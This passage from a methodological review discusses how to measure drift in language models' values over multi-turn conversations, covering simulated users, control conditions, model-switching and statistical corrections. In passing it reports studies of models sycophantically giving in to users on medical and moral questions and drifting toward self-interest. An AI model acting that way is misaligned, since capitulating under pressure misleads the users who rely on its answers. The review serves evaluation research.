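Divergence above zero isn't necessarily drift, either. Llama and GPT-4.1 assign different probabilities to the same words from the first turn, so they diverge somewhat before the conversation has had any effect. The experiment does show that drift doesn't always grow over eight or ten turns. But it measured style, format and the pursuit of a goal, and a model's values could behave differently. In the 100-turn test by Kim and colleagues, for instance, benevolence scores kept moving gradually toward neutral.

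### When the user is also a model

Many multi-turn tests use a language model as the user, because hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. That model can drift too. In the customer task, Dongre and colleagues tested the simulated customers, not the assistant that served them. Another model, o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well the customers kept to their profile and goal. The three models averaged 2.7–2.9 without reminders and 3.3–3.4 with them.

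If a simulated user loses track of its goal, a sensible assistant will change its responses too, and a tester who scores only the assistant will record this as the assistant's drift. Even when neither loses track, the choice of user can determine the result. Suppose that positions on a question range from 0 (freedom matters most) to 1 (security matters most), and that an assistant starts at 0.8 and moves a fifth of the way toward the user's last position at each turn.

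| User | User's position over time | Where the assistant ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | Stays at 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A model that starts at 0.2 and also moves a fifth of the way | Rises to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A copy of the assistant | Stays at 0.8 | 0.8 |

The assistant follows the same rule in all three cases, yet it seems to have no values of its own when talking to the script and perfectly firm ones when talking to its copy. A simulated user built from the tested model may therefore make the assistant's values look more stable than they are, since it tends to share the assistant's leanings and gives the assistant little to react to.

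A copy could also do the opposite and strengthen a view that both sides share. If each message expresses the view 5% more strongly than the last, it will be about 2.7 times as strong after 20 messages (1.05²⁰), even though no single reply changed it much. The carry-over factor in this case is greater than 1. A user with a different view, or just less enthusiasm, could stop the escalation.

Kovač and colleagues' long chats with Mixtral come close to testing this, because a second copy of the model played the user. The characters drifted toward similar values, which looks more like convergence than escalation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also cite a benchmark on which groups of language models converged more strongly than groups of people, but their own debates always paired different models. We can't tell whether the characters in the Mixtral chats became alike because the model was talking to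 itself or because the chats were long. Finding out would require running the same chats with a person or another model as the user.

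## Test designs that separate the causes

Rerunning the Mixtral chats with a different user would change one part of the context and keep the rest. The same method can separate other causes. For example, a tester could measure how a model's own earlier answer and a user's counterargument affect its agreement with an item on respect for authority. The tester would ask the question with neither in the transcript, with an earlier "yes" from the model, with a counterargument, and with both.

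| Share of runs in which the model agrees | No counterargument | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer visible | 50% | 25% |
| Earlier "yes" visible | 75% | 50% |

An ordinary conversation contains both the earlier answer and the counterargument. A tester who compares only this conversation with a fresh prompt finds 50% agreement in both, even though the earlier answer raises agreement by 25 points and the counterargument lowers it by 25. Stable answers in a dialogue therefore don't prove value inertia. If the software shortened the transcript by dropping the earlier "yes", agreement would fall to 25%.

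The two effects simply add up here, because the earlier answer has the same effect with and without the counterargument:

(50 − 25) − (75 − 50) = 0

If agreement with both present were 35%, the earlier answer would raise agreement by 25 points without the counterargument but only 10 with it. The conversation would lower agreement by 15 points overall, and there would be no single correct way to divide those points between the two causes. Detecting such an interaction takes many runs, because the margin of error for its estimated size is about 18 points with 100 runs per cell and about 9 with 400.

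The tester should write the earlier "yes" into every copy of the conversation rather than select conversations where the model happened to say yes. Selecting conversations this way would make a model that gives the same answer in every fresh conversation seem to be influenced by its earlier reply. The measure of verdict inertia has the same weakness.

Asking a model the same question twice can also change its answer, even if the tester never disagrees with it. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test that first obtains a model's moral judgment of an image and then disagrees with it. To show that the disagreement caused a reversal, a tester needs a control version in which the second message only repeats the question.

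### A control for each cause

| Control | What it removes or measures |
|---|---|
| Ask the question many times in fresh conversations | Measures random variation |
| Fork the conversation before each question | Removes the effect of one test answer on the next |
| Use neutral text of equal length | Separates length from content |
| Hide or replace the model's earlier replies | Removes self-consistency |
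| Turn memory off or open a new account | Removes notes from past conversations |
| Vary the system message, including having none | Measures the effect of standing instructions |
| Compare a fixed script with a simulated user | Shows how much the user's reactions contribute |
| Push the model in both directions | Separates following the user from a general shift |

The answer format also has to stay the same, or it becomes another confound. *STONIC* (2026) presents the same situations as ratings, as choices between two options and as open questions, so a tester can measure the effect of format separately. It takes only one answer per prompt, at the setting that minimises random variation, so it can't show how much answers vary by chance.

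*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) combined several controls in a test of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item both on its own and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit repeated every condition ten times.

On average, the history moved verdicts about five percentage points toward its majority answer. The shift was about twice as large on items where a model's fresh verdicts varied as on items where they didn't. A balanced history also moved verdicts toward "no", so some of the apparent effect of a mostly "no" history comes from having any history. A comparison with fresh prompts alone would not reveal this.

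The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of replies contained no readable verdict, which in the worst case could reduce the standardised effect from 0.17 to 0.025. The published formula gives a positive score to models that follow their history, but the reported average is negative, so we have to rely on the paper's text for the direction of the effect. Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a history full of "no" presumably also described mostly bad code or unhealthy meals. Keeping the items but hiding the verdicts would show whether the verdicts or the items mattered.

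Forking, which Kovač and colleagues used to stop questionnaire items from influencing each other, can also test whether an earlier event has a lasting effect. *PsyInterviewee* (2026) splits interviews with simulated patients into branches that share the same history. Depending on the branch, the interviewer applies pressure, offers comfort or stays neutral. Several turns later, the interviewer asks the same neutral questions in every branch, and a judge looks for links between a patient's earlier and later behaviour. For a value test, comparing the branches' average ratings would be more direct, since a judge may see links that are only coincidences.

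Neutral text is hard to choose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the reasoning before a model's answer with filler. The first filler was about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers were then about the trip. Content-free filler avoided this problem but still had an effect. In one condition, it reduced the measured drift toward self-interest from 23 to 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points after the model's own reasoning.

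Adding a neutral control can also change the conclusion. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 37% of database tasks in ordinary multi-turn conversations, 28% with a neutral turn, and 37% when the user revised the request. Revising the request seems to make no difference compared with the ordinary conversation, but seems to help compared with the neutral turn. The nine-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred tasks. Tests of reminders need a similar control, so *ContextEcho* (2026) compares a reminder of about 78 tokens with a placebo of the same structure.

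To separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's replies, *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends comparing the final message alone, with only the user's earlier messages, and with the full history. In the invented example, agreement would be 50%, 25% and 50%, showing that the user's earlier messages lower agreement and the model's replies raise it again. This design can't detect an interaction between the two because it has no version with the model's replies but without the user's earlier messages.

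In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier model replies in real conversations with short placeholders and tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-20B. By their count, only 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without the earlier conversation. A message such as "The second one is not working" may confuse a model that can't see the earlier reply, so a value question in this kind of test should make sense on its own. In the main experiment, the hidden replies came from the recorded conversations, not from the tested models. This matters for self-consistency because, in the latitude experiment with Gemma, an earlier answer had an effect only when the model took it to be its own.

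Memory and system messages are easier to control. A new account is safer than switching memory off, because some products also use other stored data, such as search history. A tester who can't see the system message can at least add instructions that favour one side of a value conflict, then the other, and see how much the answers change.

A fixed script sends every model the same messages, but some may not fit the model's replies. A simulated user avoids this by responding to what the model says, so each model has a different conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones, and that models' success with them did not reliably match their success with people. Liscio and colleagues used only one model to simulate users, and they warn that their absolute scores, including the leanings they found without steering, depend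 on that choice.

Causes are also hard to separate when the pressure grows at every turn. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), each round adds the model's last response and a new source of stress, as in a worsening conversation. A change in the tenth round could therefore come from the accumulated history or from the latest stressor. Presenting the stressors in different orders, and also testing each one without any history, would help to tell these apart.

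Pushing in both directions separates two further causes. Suppose a model agrees with an item in 50% of runs after neutral conversation, 60% after arguments for it and 30% after arguments against it. Then

effect of the arguments' direction = (60 − 30) / 2 = 15 points

general shift = (60 + 30) / 2 − 50 = −5 points

A tester who used only the arguments against the item would have reported a 20-point drop and attributed all of it to persuasion.

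### Continuing another model's conversation

Instead of hiding a model's replies, a tester can replace them with another model's. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, did this with nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Model A wrote every reply except the last, which model B wrote. The effect of the switch is

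Δ(A→B) = B's average score after A's replies − B's average score after its own replies

The study used 200 conversations from each of two tests. One asks ten questions about a passage, and the other adds instructions about format, length or wording over three turns. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect on question answering and 18 on following instructions. Chance alone would produce three or four in each test. The effects on following instructions ranged from −8 to +13 percentage points.

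The researchers then split the effects into two parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + remainder

Here, μ is the average effect of switching, α(A) is the influence of the earlier model, and β(B) is the susceptibility of the later one. The formula explained 70% of the variation in question answering and 74% in following instructions when it was used to predict switches left out of the calculation. A model's influence was fairly similar in the two tests (a correlation of about 0.6), but its susceptibility was not (about 0.2).

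A model can have high susceptibility because its own replies are unhelpful, even if it is no more easily influenced than other models. Suppose all models respond to a history in the same way, and A's replies add f(A) to the score of whichever model comes next. The effect of a switch is then f(A) − f(B), so β(B) is high when f(B) is low. This may partly explain the result for GPT-5 nano, which gained the most from other models' replies in the instruction test and whose own replies were among the least helpful to others. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini, whose replies were about as unhelpful, gained only about two points on average.

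Chance can have a similar effect because all eight switches to the same model use the same baseline. If that model happened to do badly in its own conversations, all eight estimated effects would be too high. Switches to two models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for 13 of the 18 significant effects on following instructions.

Both tests have correct answers, but a value test would need a different score, such as how far B's ratings move toward A's. Suppose that after their own conversations, A rates an item on tradition at 5.0 and B rates it at 3.0. If B rates it at 3.6 after A's replies, it has moved 30% of the way to A's rating. Only items that the two models rate differently would be informative.

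B would also have to rate the item in fresh prompts, since its own conversation may already have shifted its rating. The earlier replies should express values without rating the item itself, because B could otherwise copy the number. Every model should receive the same user messages, and each combination would need many runs. In half of the runs, the tester could tell B that another model wrote the replies, which would show whether B's rating depends on who it is told wrote them.

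Results on factual questions can't replace a test on questions about values. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three models' stated confidence as a conversation continued. It hardly changed on factual questions and rose or fell most on open-ended ones, which are closer to questions about values.

### Analysing whole conversations

Turns in one conversation are not independent observations, because each reply follows from the ones before it. If ρ is the correlation between successive turns, n turns contain roughly as much information as

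n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. In an example from Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, 200 turns with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 22. A result that seemed significant (p = 0.034) when every turn counted separately was far from significant after this correction (p = 0.51).

Schessl applied this correction and a second method to 202 conversations between five German speakers and four chat products. Of 81 associations that had seemed significant, 34 (42%) failed. In a separate set of 50 conversations, 57% of the associations that had passed appeared again, compared with 30% of those that had failed. The 42% figure may not apply elsewhere because it comes from five users and one set of measures.

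The second method, the bootstrap, is easy to apply to a value test. The tester randomly draws as many conversations as the original sample contains, putting each one back after drawing it, then recalculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. All turns of a conversation must stay together in each draw, and so must different versions of the same conversation. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) follows this rule by drawing the same conversations for all ten languages and every condition. In the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, a tester would have to draw whole scenarios. With only five scenarios for each pair of values, the margins would probably be wide.

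Testers should also report the score at every turn, because the final answer doesn't show whether the score held steady or fell and then recovered. Kim and colleagues tracked benevolence over 100 turns and averaged the scores in blocks of 20, which reduces noise but can hide a sudden change.

Scores for single turns are useful only if they are reliable. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, clinicians agreed reasonably well about final replies (0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on individual turns was 0.03, so the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis.

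When a language model scores the replies, the conversation history can also influence its scores. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare replies written with and without access to the earlier replies. When GPT-5 read the full history, it rated the replies written without access modestly lower, but when it read only the user's messages, it often rated the two sets about equally. A value tester can check for this effect by having the judge score the same replies with and without the history. If the gap between the two scores grows from turn to turn, part of the apparent drift comes from the judge.

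A judge's own past scores may also bias its later ones, as Temkit's results suggest. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test in which the judge scores the same answer with no extra information, with a note that the answer is a revision, or with both that note and a randomly chosen earlier score. The difference between the last two conditions shows the effect of the earlier score. Giving the judge a fresh context for each reply avoids the problem.

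### Do fresh answers predict later ones?

A fresh test might predict how often a model will do something in conversation, or only which models will do it more often than others. If every model's rate rose by ten percentage points in conversation, fresh tests would still rank the models correctly but would underestimate each rate by ten points.

Research on sycophancy suggests that it can be either higher or lower in multi-turn tests than in single-turn tests. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave in to users on medical questions in 2.53% of single-turn tests and 6.99% of multi-turn tests. The rate rose from 2.84% to 9.45% for Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 0.81% to 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that multi-turn pressure made models' reasoning more sycophantic on one set of image questions but less so on the others.

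*FIGS* (2026), which scores sycophancy over whole conversations, found only 6% of failures in the first reply and at least 57% in the last two. But the judge quoted the sentence that showed the failure most clearly, so an early lapse would not count if a later one was more obvious. First replies may fail more often than the 6% suggests.

Comparisons between different sets of tasks are less informative. Models scored 0.742 on the single-turn tasks in *DistressBench* and 0.685 on the multi-turn ones, but the multi-turn tasks may have been harder or had stricter scoring rules. *TurnWise* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt.

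Most of the evidence on values compares questionnaires with other single-turn tests. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 between models' scores on the Portrait Values Questionnaire and their choices in realistic scenarios. The correlation for people was 0.4, so part of the mismatch between scores and choices may come from the questionnaire or the scenarios rather than anything specific to models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that models' self-descriptions do not predict their behavior in concrete situations.

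Song and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.31, between questionnaire scores and everyday replies. They also checked whether the two tests could be expected to agree. People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the everyday replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the replies measure something related to the questionnaire.

Noise limits such correlations too. If a test's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself, the highest correlation we can expect between two tests is

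√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If a fresh questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a measure of values in conversation has a reliability of 0.5, the highest possible correlation between them is about 0.63. A correlation of 0.3 would then be about half of the maximum, which is weak but not negligible.

The ten-turn conversations of Liscio and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Without steering, the average absolute difference between the first and tenth replies was 0.53 standard deviations of their probe's scores, across three models and two pairs of values. It ranged from almost zero for Llama 70B on universalism and power to 0.97 for Qwen on the same pair, so the first reply predicted the last well in one case and poorly in the other. However, the first replies answered requests for advice rather than a questionnaire, and a model played the user.

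None of these experiments gives models a value questionnaire in fresh prompts and then measures the same values in their long conversations with people. A study that did both could use the questionnaire scores to predict the conversation scores for models it had not yet examined. It should also check whether these predictions are more accurate than assuming that every model will behave like the average of the others.
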